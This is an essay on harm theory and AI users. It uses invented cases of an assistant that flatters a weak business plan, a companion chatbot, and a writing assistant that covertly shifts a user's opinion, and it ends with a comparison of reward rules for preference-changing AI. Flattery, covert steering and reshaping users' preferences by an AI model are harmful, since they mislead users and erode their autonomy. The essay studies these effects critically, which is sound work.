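# Whether effects that AI users endorse or never notice count as harms

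## What it means for an effect to be a harm

People use AI systems for writing, advice, feedback, and company. These systems also affect users in ways that go beyond the task, and users often welcome these effects or fail to notice them. Whether such an effect can still be a harm is a version of an old question in ethics, which is whether something can be bad for a person who likes it or doesn't know about it. The question also matters in practice, because a developer who waits for complaints won't hear about either kind of effect.

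None of these three invented users complains about the AI they use. Owen shows an AI assistant his plan for a mobile bicycle-repair business. The plan assumes about three times as many customers as his town could supply, but the assistant calls it impressive and ready to show a lender. Ruth lives alone and talks every evening to a companion chatbot, a program that offers something like friendship. She looks forward to these talks and would be sorry to lose them. Farid is using a writing assistant to write to his local newspaper about a proposed congestion charge. He starts out mildly in favour, but the assistant's phrasings lean the other way. He accepts many of them and ends up mildly against the charge without noticing any influence.

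Whether AI users have been harmed depends partly on what harm is and partly on what determines their well-being, meaning how well their lives go for them. Gardner (2021), in *What Is Harming?*, distinguishes the first as the measure of harm and the second as its currency. The measure needs to be settled first because disagreements about it can easily be mistaken for disagreements about well-being.

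### The counterfactual comparative account

The most popular measure of harm among philosophers is the counterfactual comparative account, which holds that an event harms a person if their well-being is lower than it would have been without the event. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) states this in terms of possible worlds. An event harms someone overall when they are better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur, meaning the one most similar to the actual world. The size of the harm is the difference in their well-being between the two worlds.

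An effect can harm someone in one respect without harming them overall. Life-saving surgery cuts a patient open, but it also keeps the patient alive, which counts for more. Philosophers call the cutting a pro tanto harm (a harm as far as it goes) and deny that the surgery harms the patient overall. Owen's pleasure in the praise is likewise a benefit as far as it goes, but it doesn't settle whether he is harmed overall.

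Suppose that Owen's well-being over the next few years would be 50 with no assistant, 60 with the flattering one he has, and 70 with a candid one. The flattering assistant leaves him 10 better off than he would be with no assistant, but 10 worse off than he would be with the candid one. These results differ only because they use different baselines, where a baseline is the alternative with which one compares the actual outcome.

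On this account, we choose which event to assess, and the facts then determine the baseline, which is what would have happened without that event. This still leaves a lot of room in choosing the event. Suppose the assistant also corrects Owen's spreadsheet and drafts his letters, and that this help makes him better off by 20 while the flattery makes him worse off by 10. With both, he is at 60 (50 + 20 − 10). He would be at 50 without the product, and at 70 with the help but not the flattery. So the product benefits him and the flattery harms him, and the two claims are consistent.

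Some philosophers think that comparisons of this kind are all there is to harm. *Harm and causation* (Northcott, 2015) builds a contrast into its analysis of harm. Alastair Norcross goes further and accepts only statements of the form "this act was worse for her than that one, and better than a third". Eggleston, in *Some Acts Really Harm*, replies that some acts harm people without qualification, and that Norcross's view has strange results. For example, a speaker could say that yesterday he truthfully called an act a harming although the act was not one. In *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (2025), Norcross agrees that this is strange but keeps his view. Naming the alternative every time removes most of the confusion from arguments about AI products, and it doesn't require taking a side in this debate.

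### Choosing a baseline

How the person was doing before is a misleading baseline. Suppose Ruth is lonelier this year than last because her closest friend has moved away, but would be lonelier still without the chatbot. In a before-and-after comparison, the loneliness caused by her friend's departure would count as harm from the chatbot. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, makes the same point with a patient whose disease worsens under treatment, but more slowly than it would have otherwise. The treatment helps, and a good baseline has to hold the disease constant, as medical researchers do when they compare treated patients with untreated ones.

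Immerman's own proposal is that an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than if the agent had done nothing to them. For Owen, doing nothing means having no assistant, and he would be worse off without one, so on this account he isn't harmed. Johansson and Risberg (2025) point out in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* that the proposal can give the wrong result when an agent does several things at once. In one of their cases, a woman kicks someone fairly hard while singing her a very nice song, and the song gives more pleasure than the kick gives pain. The victim would have been worse off had the woman done nothing, so Immerman's account absurdly implies that the kick does no harm. Owen's case has the same structure, with the spreadsheet help in place of the song and the flattery in place of the kick. Comparing his situation with having no assistant is a sensible way to decide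 whether he should have the product at all, but a poor way to judge the flattery.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) uses two baselines, a world without the companion and a world in which the companion has a more responsible design. It counts the companion as harmful if the user is worse off overall than in at least one of these worlds. Its example is a jealous companion that discourages its user from seeing other people, where a better-designed one would not have left the user isolated. By this standard, Owen's assistant harms him, because 60 is less than 70.

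Yet Knox and colleagues also decline to count a failure to benefit as a harm, because the same failure might occur in the alternative world too. This is hard to reconcile with comparing the product to a better design if we measure benefits from life without the product, where Owen would be at 50. At 60, he has then received a benefit and only missed a larger one, so the comparison with a better design can never show a harm that the comparison with no product would miss. If we instead measure benefits from the responsible design, at 70, the exclusion covers only improvements beyond what responsibility requires, such as an assistant that would have taken him to 80. This second reading is consistent and probably the intended one.

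"Responsible" is a moral word, though, so whether Owen has come to harm now depends on what a developer owes him. Immerman objects to baselines of this type because an act can harm someone without violating an obligation. A parent who throws a rock at a dog to stop it attacking a toddler does the right thing but still hurts the dog, and a moral baseline can't count that as a harm.

The same problem arises with the first trait that Knox and colleagues examine, the absence of natural endpoints in relationships with chatbots. They admit that human relationships, which do end, may cause no less suffering, and they base their case for harm on a comparison with a companion designed to let the relationship wind down. But a product that lacks a helpful feature looks very much like one that fails to benefit its users.

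Philosophers who defend the counterfactual account have faced this difficulty before. Hanna discusses a case of Ben Bradley's in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin is worse off than if he had received the clubs, so the account implies that Batman's change of mind harms him, which strikes Bradley as wrong. As Hanna reports it, Justin Klocksiem answers such cases by considering how close the better outcome was to happening. People tend to see a harm when someone had to intervene to prevent the good outcome, and a failure to benefit when someone would have had to intervene to bring it about. Hanna accepts much of this and adds that Batman may well harm Robin, but not very much.

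In Owen's case, the test would depend on the company's history. The better world was close if engineers had a candid version ready and managers replaced it with the flattering one because users rated it higher, but remote if nobody knew how to build a candid assistant. Owen's assistant gave praise and Farid's made suggestions, so both at least did something. Ruth's case is harder because her chatbot's main fault, if it has one, may be that it never encourages her to ring her sister.

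### When another app would have done the same

Suppose Owen would otherwise have opened a rival app within the hour, and that app would have praised his plan just as warmly. Without the first assistant's flattery, he would still have ended up at 60, so the counterfactual account implies that the flattery did him no harm. If the rival app would also have urged him to quit his job, leaving him at 40, the account implies that the first assistant's flattery benefited him by 20.

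In the standard example of the preemption problem, again from Norcross, a man named Bobby Knight chokes a philosopher in a rage. If Knight hadn't taken anger-management classes, he would have dismembered the philosopher. Choking the philosopher surely harms him, yet it leaves him better off than he would otherwise have been.

To fix this, Hanna compares the choking with a world in which Knight makes no attempt to hurt the man, given that he was free not to. Under this test, a company would do harm by shipping a mildly flattering product even if it would otherwise have shipped a worse one for the same purpose. The test does not cover the rival-app case, where someone else controls the alternative. Hanna accepts that the first act in such a case does no overall harm but adds, drawing on work by Neil Feit, that it belongs to a group of events that together leave the victim worse off. This seems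 to describe Owen's position fairly, since neither app's flattery makes him worse off by itself, but the two together make him worse off by 10. A developer who argues that users would only have gone elsewhere may be right about its own product, but that argument does not address the combined loss.

Bradley goes further and concludes from such failures that moral philosophers should give up the concept of harm. *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm* (2025) reviews the arguments for that conclusion and finds none good enough. Still, Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, suspect that the counterfactual account and its main causal rival are both false. The dispute matters less than one might expect, because someone who drops the word "harm" can still ask whether Owen is worse off at 60 than he would have been at 70, and who is responsible for the difference.

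Another way out is to define harm without a comparison. As Unruh explains in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, a person suffers harm on a comparative account by being worse off, and on a non-comparative account by being badly off. Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, rejects comparative models and understands harm as a condition that clashes with a person's will or creates a gulf between her will and her life. Elizabeth Harman counts states such as pain, disease and injury as harms. On views like these, a harm is still a harm even if something else would have caused it anyway. Shiffrin, for example, holds that killing an innocent person is harmful even if someone else would have killed her a moment later.

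But such views overlook people who lose a great deal and still end up all right. In *Harm*, Rabenberg (2015) describes a genius whose brain injury leaves her with average intelligence and ambitions to match. Nothing clashes with her will, and she is not badly off by any ordinary standard, but the injury has plainly harmed her. Her case bears directly on endorsed effects, which are effects the affected person approves of, because the injury that reduced her abilities also removed her reason to mind. The comparative account, despite its faults, handles such effects better.

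### Not noticing, and approving

The comparative account does not require anyone to be aware of the harm, since W1 can be lower than W0 without anyone knowing it. In Rabenberg's example, someone breaks your arm while you are unconscious and restores it before you wake.

Before people can complain about an effect, they also have to notice it, trace it to its source and recognise that it is bad for them. Farid has not noticed that his view has shifted. If he came across an old message in which he supported the congestion charge, he would notice the shift but might well attribute it to his own thinking, and so miss its source. Owen knows that he received praise and where it came from, but he does not recognise that it is bad for him, because he takes it for an honest assessment and cannot see what he will lose by it.

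These failures call for different remedies. A label on the suggestions may be enough to show Farid the source. Finding the effect may require a comparison with people who wrote without the assistant, which no single user can make. Helping a user see that an effect is bad is more delicate, because it assumes that the effect is bad. Ruth knows that she relies on her chatbot and likes it that way, and it is unclear whether she has lost anything that she fails to recognise.

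When Owen presses a thumbs-up button under the assistant's verdict, he approves of it in the moment. Endorsement on reflection is the approval he would keep after learning and thinking over the relevant facts, including the size of his town and the assistant's habit of praising nearly everything. Owen would probably withdraw his approval, while Ruth might keep hers. Farid has approved of nothing, though on reflection he might stand by his new opinion and still resent how he came to it.

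Knox and colleagues draw a related distinction using the example of a person who wants a cigarette now and also wants to stop smoking. Giving him one serves what they call first-order agency and neglects second-order agency. The smoker has conflicting desires, while Owen lacks information, so better information would help Owen more than it would help the smoker. Even settled approval may not rule out harm. Shiffrin considers a patient who is glad, all things considered, of a benefit that someone gave her by harmful means and without her consent. Shiffrin thinks the patient could still fairly claim compensation for the harm.

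### Wrongs, and what well-being consists in

A claim to compensation also raises the question of whether someone was wronged. To wrong someone is to treat them in a way that violates a claim they have on others, whether or not it leaves them worse off. In Rabenberg's example, a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars suffers the same harm whether the money is stolen or lost by accident, but only the theft wrongs them. The dog hit by the parent's rock was harmed but, on most views, not wronged. Farid could have been wronged without being harmed, if he has a claim against covert steering and his new opinion leaves him no worse off.

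The remaining question is what makes someone better or worse off. Bradley wants an account of harm to stay neutral between theories of well-being, and people often praise the counterfactual account for doing so. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, calls this neutrality illusory because judgements about harm already draw on unstated views of what is good for people. In any case, we need a theory of well-being to judge whether these three users are worse off. On an experiential account, people can be made worse off only by a change in the quality of their experience. On a preference-based account, they are worse off when what they want, or would want if informed, is not the case. On an objective-list account, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whatever they feel about them or want.

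Owen's scores of 50, 60 and 70 were stipulated, and each account would assign different ones. If his business struggles on for years and he enjoys every month of it, an experiential account could well rank the flattering assistant above the candid one.

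## The view that only a change in experience can harm

The best-known experiential account is hedonism, the view that pleasure and pain alone determine how well a life goes. Jeremy Bentham set it out in 1789, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed it over the following century, and a few philosophers, including Roger Crisp, still defend it. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble (2016) gives a strict definition, on which two beings who felt exactly the same pleasures and pains during their lives cannot differ in how well their lives went.

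Philosophers call the principle behind all experiential accounts the experience requirement. It covers benefits as well as harms, and one can accept it without being a hedonist. For example, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a theory on which people are better off when they believe they are getting what they want, whether or not they are. Bramble thinks the requirement leads to hedonism, but he assumes that pleasures and pains are the only features of experience that matter. Whether he is right makes little difference to the cases of Owen, Ruth and Farid, which depend mostly on the requirement itself.

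The requirement allows that people can be harmed without feeling hurt. Suppose a spam filter hides an invitation to a dinner that Ruth would have loved. She spends a pleasant evening at home and never learns about the dinner. Her evening would have felt better without the filter, so on the comparative measure the filter harmed her. If the dinner would have been no more enjoyable than her evening at home, and nothing pleasant would have come of it later, the filter did her no harm.

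### The case for the requirement

Suppose a woman Ruth knew slightly at school stops thinking well of her and dies without telling anyone. The loss never reaches Ruth's experience, and her conversations and moods are exactly what they would have been. Someone might still insist that her life has got worse, but it is hard to point to anything that has got worse for Ruth herself. Bramble says that such an event does not "touch" or "get to" her.

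Bramble offers an argument to the many philosophers who don't share this intuition. If something could harm a person without affecting her experience, it could also harm her after her death, when she no longer has any experience. But nothing can harm or benefit the dead. So nothing can harm a person without affecting her experience. In support of the second premise, he points to artists such as Vincent van Gogh, whose enormous success came only after they died. If posthumous events could benefit people, he argues, van Gogh's life would have turned out fairly fortunate, which it plainly wasn't.

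Bramble admits that this argument is not decisive, because posthumous fame might have been only slightly good for van Gogh, but he can't think of a reason why such benefits would always have to be slight. The first premise can also be doubted, since one could hold that events affect people's well-being only while they are alive. Bramble responds by asking why being alive should matter if experience doesn't, which somewhat weakens his opponents' position.

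The requirement also explains why a person can be well or badly off and a stone can't. But the weaker claim that only beings with experiences have well-being explains this equally well, and it doesn't imply that their well-being can change only when their experience does.

### Friends who despise you in secret

The standard counterexample comes from Nagel's *Death* (1970). A man's friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back, while others who despise him treat him politely to his face. He never finds out or suffers as a result. On an experiential account, none of this is a misfortune for him, which Nagel considers a drastic restriction on what can be good or bad for people. Nagel also holds that breaking a promise to a dying man injures the man after his death, so he would reject Bramble's second premise too.

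In a later version of the essay, Nagel adds an argument about why people are unhappy when they discover a betrayal. He thinks the natural view is that the discovery makes them unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed. An experiential account implies the reverse, that betrayal is bad because its discovery makes people unhappy. If a deceived man had lost nothing until he found out, it would be odd for him to grieve over the years before.

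One reply is that the case is much harder to imagine than it looks. Bramble discusses a similar example, a businessman who is happy because he believes his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but whose children hate him, whose wife is unfaithful and whose colleagues despise him. According to Bramble, "no family could be that good at faking it", at least not for years. Their coldness would show in small ways, and the man would miss some of the pleasures of being loved, even if he never suspected anything. If so, the deception affects his experience, and hedonism can count it as a harm.

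Another reply is that our intuition reflects the suffering that deception usually causes. People who deceive you tend to cheat you, abandon you or let the truth slip, and all of this hurts. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers (2013) draws on research into intuition to argue that the mind matches a bare, unrealistic story to the closest real experiences it has stored, which have features that the story leaves out or even denies. Someone who reads that the man never suffers may therefore still react as if he will.

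This would explain why secret contempt seems bad even if it is harmless. It also partly answers Nagel's argument, because news that your friends despise you is a warning of trouble ahead, and it makes sense for a warning to hurt. It works less well for a woman who learns on her deathbed that her husband never loved her. No further trouble can follow, but her distress doesn't look like a mistake. A hedonist could say that she is distressed about how her husband treated her and not about her own well-being. This is reasonable, since he may have wronged her without harming her, but many people will find it incomplete.

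### The experience machine

In his 1974 thought experiment, the experience machine, Robert Nozick removes the risk of discovery by stipulation. You float in a tank while a machine stimulates your brain to give you any experience you want, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. In Nozick's 1989 version, you enter for the rest of your life and forget that you entered. The beings who run the machine are trustworthy, and everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay behind.

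If only experience matters, nothing would be better for you than plugging into the experience machine. Most people judge that plugging in would not be best. Nozick's explanation is that we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. Many philosophers concluded that contact with reality is good for people in itself, and therefore that hedonism is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this conclusion is an inference to the best explanation, because a widespread preference for reality doesn't prove that reality is good for anyone. The argument is weaker if something else explains the preference.

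Felipe De Brigard's rival explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. In a 2010 study, he asked students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could now unplug. The Chronicle of Higher Education describes three versions. In one, the students learned nothing about their real lives, in another they learned that they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and in the third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. If people simply valued reality, nearly everyone should have chosen to unplug in the Monaco version, but only half did. The prison version is less informative because people have an obvious reason to avoid prison. De Brigard also mentions risk aversion as a possible influence in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025).

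A weakness of De Brigard's design is that the machine is now the status quo, so the same bias would favour staying in it. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, tried to remove the bias. His participants chose for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed himself far more in the machine. A small majority thought the machine would be best for the stranger, whereas only 16 per cent of the students who read Nozick's original story chose to plug in.

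Status quo bias explains only part of this difference. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, attributes 16 points of the 40-point gap to removing distracting details, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to dividing the person's past between the machine and reality. Only the last of these changes isolates status quo bias, though choosing for a stranger may also weaken people's attachment to their current lives.

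*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) objects that Boris's life in the machine is much more enjoyable than his life outside it. Someone could think that reality is good for people and still choose the machine because the extra pleasure is worth more. Rowland therefore told participants that Boris would be equally happy either way, and about 90 per cent chose reality.

| Survey | Situation | Participants | Chose real life |
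|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's original story | 79 | 84% |
| De Brigard | Already in a machine, real life not described | 24 | 54% |
| De Brigard | Already in a machine, really a prisoner | 24 | 13% |
| De Brigard | Already in a machine, really a rich artist | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers | Boris, far happier in the machine | 77 | 45% |
| Rowland | Boris, equally happy either way | 81 | 90% |
| Weijers | Own choice, machine for one person | 140 | 58% |
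| Weijers | The same, with family and friends already in machines | 101 | 32% |

Rowland's survey didn't let participants answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this severely undermines the result. That seems too harsh, because people who saw no difference should have split about evenly, and only one of the 73 who chose reality explained that it made no difference. A better objection is that participants lost no happiness by choosing reality, since the two lives were equally happy. Even someone nearly certain that hedonism is true has a reason to choose reality, in case hedonism is false. So the survey suggests that people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much.

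The last two rows of the table also pose a problem for an experiential account. In both situations, the machine supplies enhanced versions of the people you love, so your experience inside it would be equally good in both. Yet far more people accept the machine when their real family and friends have already gone into machines. Part of the reason is surely that real life without them would be lonelier. But participants may also have been reluctant to leave the real people behind for copies, and on an experiential account the difference between them doesn't matter if the copies feel the same.

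Weijers concludes that his least biased scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories that count only mental states. The surveys show that the experience machine does not decisively refute these theories, as many philosophers thought it did, but they don't show that experience is all that matters.

### Why good ratings don't settle the matter

If only experience counts, whether a product harms users depends on how their lives feel to them, which is different from whether they approve of the product or what they report. Users therefore may not have the last word on whether it harms them, even though nobody else has their experiences.

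To show that approval and benefit can differ, Bramble describes an old man in 1964 who disapproves of the Beatles. His wife keeps playing their records, and one day he is horrified to find himself enjoying "Please Please Me". Bramble thinks the pleasure makes him better off in one respect even though he objects to it. By the same reasoning, a user can welcome an effect that makes her life feel worse.

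People also misjudge their own moods. Daniel Haybron, whom Bramble quotes, calls one form of this ignorance reflective blindness. In his example, someone living with a whining refrigerator stops noticing the noise. When the compressor cuts out, she notices the silence and also that she has a headache. The noise was making her experience unpleasant all along, but she couldn't have reported it even if someone had asked whether she was enjoying herself. Haybron adds that tense people often discover they are tense only when they get a massage. If he is right, a user can sincerely report feeling fine while a conversation is making her anxious.

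People also make errors when they remember an experience. In research by Daniel Kahneman and Donald Redelmeier, patients reported their pain during a medical procedure and later judged the procedure as a whole. Their later judgements depended mainly on the pain at its worst and in the final minutes, and the length of the procedure made little difference.

Suppose a user's enjoyment of a chatbot in the four half-hours of one evening is 4, 4, 4 and 9, and on another evening it is 7, 7, 7 and 6. The second evening contained more enjoyment, 27 points against 21. But if she remembers each evening as the average of its best and last half-hours, she will rate the first 9 and the second 6.5. A developer who selects for ratings could then end up with a chatbot that is dull for most of a conversation and very warm at the end.

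Even perfectly accurate ratings can miss a harm that comes later. Suppose a companion chatbot raises a user's mood by 2 points on each of 30 evenings. During that month he neglects his friends, and his mood is then 1 point lower on each of the next 90 days than it would have been without the chatbot. If we count each evening and each later day equally, the calculation is:

(30 × 2) − (90 × 1) = 60 − 90 = −30

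He rated every evening highly, and every rating was correct. He never connected his later low mood with the chatbot, so he had no reason to complain. A study that ended less than 60 days after his last conversation would have found a net benefit, because the later losses would not yet have cancelled the initial gain of 60. Trials have to establish whether real companion chatbots have effects like this, but on an experiential account, such an effect would clearly be a harm.

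Adding up points in this way fits Bentham's version of hedonism, which measures pleasures by features such as intensity and duration. Bramble, by contrast, thinks that a pleasure that brings nothing new adds nothing in itself to how well a life goes, although it may still refresh or sustain the person. His summary of hedonism treats pains similarly, by kind and degree. If the 30 evenings all felt alike, and so did the 90 low days, he would give little weight to either total. This large disagreement between hedonists matters for any product that people use in the same way every day.

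### Owen, Ruth and Farid

On an experiential account, the false praise harmed Owen only if it made his life feel worse overall than candid advice would have. Its falsity is not itself a harm. Candid advice might have made him miserable for an afternoon, but if the flattery leads him to borrow money for a business with too few customers, he may worry for months. The assistant will then have harmed him, even though he enjoyed the praise. If he enjoys running the struggling business more than he would have enjoyed the alternative, the assistant has benefited him.

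On this view, it doesn't matter in itself whether the chatbot cares about Ruth. The chatbot does her no harm if her evenings and the rest of her life feel at least as good as they would have without it. Her satisfaction is evidence that they do, but she can't easily compare her evenings with the ones she would have spent with her sister. Bramble would worry about her more than Bentham would, because Bramble doubts that anyone can get the full range of the pleasures of love and friendship from something that only imitates affection. He also thinks a person could miss those pleasures for years without realising it. Whether this happens with chatbots depends on how conversations with them feel over the long run.

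On this view, the change in Farid's opinion doesn't harm him, because being mildly against a congestion charge feels much the same as being mildly in favour of it. The assistant could still harm him indirectly, for instance if his letter starts a quarrel with a neighbour. Anyone who thinks the change itself was bad for him, perhaps because he wanted to make up his own mind, needs a different account of well-being.

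## The view that harm is the frustration of what a person wants

Farid may care about making up his own mind. If he does, the writing assistant has left him without something he wants, whether or not he ever finds out. On a preference-based account, which philosophers usually call the desire-fulfilment theory, this is enough to make him worse off. A desire is fulfilled in this sense when what the person wants is the case, even if the person doesn't feel fulfilled. Most defenders of the theory think that stronger desires matter more.

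### Judging a life by its owner's standard

The account is attractive mainly because it judges each life by the standards of the person living it. Peter Railton holds that what is good for someone must connect with what they would find compelling or attractive, at least if they were rational and aware. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, thinks this seems right to many people. It is hard to believe that we could benefit someone by giving her things that don't appeal to her and never will.

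An experiential account can break this connection, because people want more than pleasant experiences. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, mentions that Sigmund Freud refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking in torment to being confused and euphoric. It seems presumptuous to insist that the euphoria would have been better for him.

The account also explains how something can harm people without their knowing. Parfit describes someone who strongly wants other people not to deceive him. If they deceive him anyway, his life goes worse, even if he never suspects it. The man in Nagel's example therefore loses something as soon as his friends turn on him, which would make sense of any grief he felt when he found out.

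Heathwood adds that the account can explain why knowledge and friendship seem good for everyone, since nearly everyone wants them. When he imagines someone with no interest in friendship, he finds it at least as plausible that friendship would not benefit that person as that it would.

### Actual, informed and ideal preferences

The simplest version counts whatever people actually want, but people often want things because they lack information. In Heathwood's example, a man longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has become severely allergic to cherries. The usual fix is to count what he would want if he knew and vividly appreciated all the relevant facts, except facts about what is good for him. If Owen knew how few customers his town can supply, he probably wouldn't want the loan.

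Heathwood thinks the simple version can handle such cases without the repair. Eating the pie is good for the man in itself, but it makes him ill, which frustrates many of his other desires. Similarly, opening the business gives Owen something he wants, but the debts frustrate his wishes to keep his savings and sleep at night. Both versions can therefore count the flattery as harmful overall. The simple version does so only because of what happens to Owen later, while the repaired version does so because an informed Owen would not have wanted the loan.

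Satisfying a person's informed preferences may not benefit them as they are now. James Griffin pointed out that he might love caviar if he fully appreciated it, but that giving him caviar now wouldn't benefit him, because he hasn't acquired the taste. Similarly, a fully informed Owen might enjoy a forty-page critique of his plan that the actual Owen would never finish.

Railton's ideal-adviser version avoids this by defining what is good for Owen as what a fully informed Owen would want for the Owen who lacks the information. That might be a short, clear warning. But Heathwood notes that an ideal adviser could despise his ignorant counterpart and wish him ill. We could stipulate that the adviser wants only what is good for Owen, but the theory would then be circular, because it would define what is good for Owen as whatever someone who wants what is good for Owen would want for him.

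### Which wants concern a person's own life

Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has a disease that people believe is fatal. Out of sympathy, he strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit knowing. If fulfilling any desire benefits the person who has it, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible.

He therefore considers a version that counts only desires about one's own life, which he calls the Success Theory. He imagines being an exile who can never learn what happens to his children. On the Success Theory, it is not bad for him if an avalanche kills one of them. But it is bad for him if their lives go badly because of mistakes he made in raising them, since he strongly wanted to be a successful parent.

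This may exclude too much. As Heathwood observes, some people want their team to win as intensely as they want anything for themselves, and it seems wrong to say that a victory does them no good. One alternative is to count the fulfilment of any desire, provided the person is aware of it. This handles both the fan and the stranger sensibly, but it rules out harms that people never notice. For example, a husband's affair would not harm his wife if she never discovered it and it changed nothing else she cares about.

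In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, Heathwood argues that the most plausible form of the desire theory is also the most plausible form of hedonism, because pleasure is the subjective satisfaction of desire. Anyone who accepts this has much less reason to prefer the desire theory in cases like Farid's. Other philosophers keep the unrestricted theory and accept that the stranger's recovery benefits Parfit.

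For AI users, the Success Theory seems the most useful version, because it separates complaints about a person's own life from complaints about other things. Farid's wish to make up his own mind is about his own life, so it gives him a clear claim to have been worse off. His original wish for the congestion charge to go ahead does not, because it is mainly about his town.

### Wants that people would rather not have

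A smoker who wants a cigarette and also wants to quit has conflicting desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt called a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. His main example was an unwilling addict. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, this addict wants the drug, wants not to take it, and wants to be moved by the desire not to take it. Frankfurt contrasted her with a "wanton" addict, who has the same conflict but doesn't care which desire wins.

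This suggests a version of the preference-based account on which only the desires that people want to have count towards their well-being. The smoker would then gain nothing by satisfying his craving, and an app would not benefit its users by feeding a habit they disliked.

Parfit shows why such a restriction is appealing. Suppose he injects you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The drug is neither pleasant nor painful, and he guarantees a free supply, so you satisfy the desire at once each day. If we add up fulfilled desires, weighted by strength, these mornings easily outweigh your mild wish not to be an addict, and we have to conclude that the injection has improved your life, which hardly anyone would accept.

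But Parfit also shows that ignoring unwanted desires would be a mistake. Someone in agony has a strong desire for it to stop and would much prefer not to have this desire. If unwanted desires didn't count, the agony wouldn't be bad for them. Parfit prefers to count only "global" preferences, which concern a whole life or a large part of it. On this view, the injection harms you because, both before and after it, you would prefer a life without the addiction. Heathwood objects that some people never form such preferences, and that animals can't. He suggests counting only desires for things a person finds truly appealing, not things they are merely disposed to seek. This would exclude the desire of someone who keeps opening an app without finding anything in it attractive.

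Sumner (1996), in *Welfare, happiness, and ethics*, rejects hedonism and desire theories but keeps the idea that people's own attitudes determine how well they are doing. On his view, well-being is authentic happiness, which means being satisfied with one's life in a way that is informed and autonomous. Owen's happiness isn't informed if he is pleased with his prospects only because he believes the false praise, and users' contentment with a product isn't autonomous if the company manipulated them into it.

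Sumner's view would let a developer take user satisfaction seriously while still asking how it came about. But information and autonomy come in degrees, and someone has to decide how much of each is enough. If each user's own priorities determine this, the satisfaction of a user who doesn't mind being deceived meets Sumner's conditions. *Authentic Happiness* (2010) argues that these conditions lead him to an extreme form of subjectivism. Setting a standard independent of the user would avoid this, but it would also weaken the claim that the view respects the user's own judgement.

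### When the system changes what its user wants

All these versions become harder to apply when an AI system changes the preferences we judge it by. Suppose Ines values an evening with friends at 8 and an evening with a chatbot at 3. After months of using the chatbot, she values them at 4 and 7, and she spends her evenings with it. Without the chatbot, she would have kept her old preferences and continued to spend her evenings with friends.

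| | With friends | With the chatbot | Effect of moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old preferences | 8 | 3 | −5 |
| New preferences | 4 | 7 | +3 |

Moving to evenings with a chatbot is a loss of 5 by her old preferences and a gain of 3 by her new ones. More information won't settle whether she lost or gained if she knew what both kinds of evening were like all along.

Richard Brandt thought changing desires were the fundamental difficulty for this kind of account. R. M. Hare proposed counting only people's desires about the present, at the time they have them. On this rule, Ines's evenings with friends were worth 8 when she had her old preferences, and her evenings with the chatbot are worth 7 now, so the change has left her worse off by 1 per evening. But if she went back to her friends with her new preferences, those evenings would be worth only 4. Hare's rule therefore implies both that she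 would be better off if she had never changed and that, having changed, she should stay with the chatbot.

Parfit considers a choice between reading *King Lear* at home and going to a party, where he would be glad of his choice either way. He suggests comparing how strongly he would prefer the option he chose in each case. By this comparison, Ines is worse off, because she would prefer her friends by 5 if she had stayed with them, but prefers the chatbot by only 3 now that she has moved to it.

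This seems right, but the result depends on how thoroughly the chatbot changed her. If she now valued her friends at 1 and the chatbot at 9, her new preference would have a strength of 8 and outweigh the old one. A more manipulative chatbot would then have benefited her. Global preferences don't clearly help either, because Ines may now prefer her new life as a whole, whereas Parfit's addict always regrets the addiction.

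### Eight rules for changing preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). The standard model for training an AI system to make a series of decisions is a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action, the situation changes, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Training looks for the policy, or way of choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

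Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the user's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the situation. They call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. The model doesn't specify which θ to use at each step, so one has to choose before adding up the rewards. If no policy is best according to every θ that the user could reach, they call the problem normatively ambiguous.

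They compare eight rules for making the choice. For Ines, the results are as follows.

| Rule | Preferences that count | Effect on Ines | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at each step | Loss of 1 | Can reward making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Gain of 3 | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those she had at the start | Loss of 5 | Can lock in preferences she would have outgrown |
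| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | Loss of 5 | Gives no credit for helping her improve on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each step, with no influence on them allowed | Forbids the change | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, looking one step ahead | Loss of 5 on the first evening | Misses delayed costs |
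| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Someone has to justify the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Forbids the move | Often allows only inaction |

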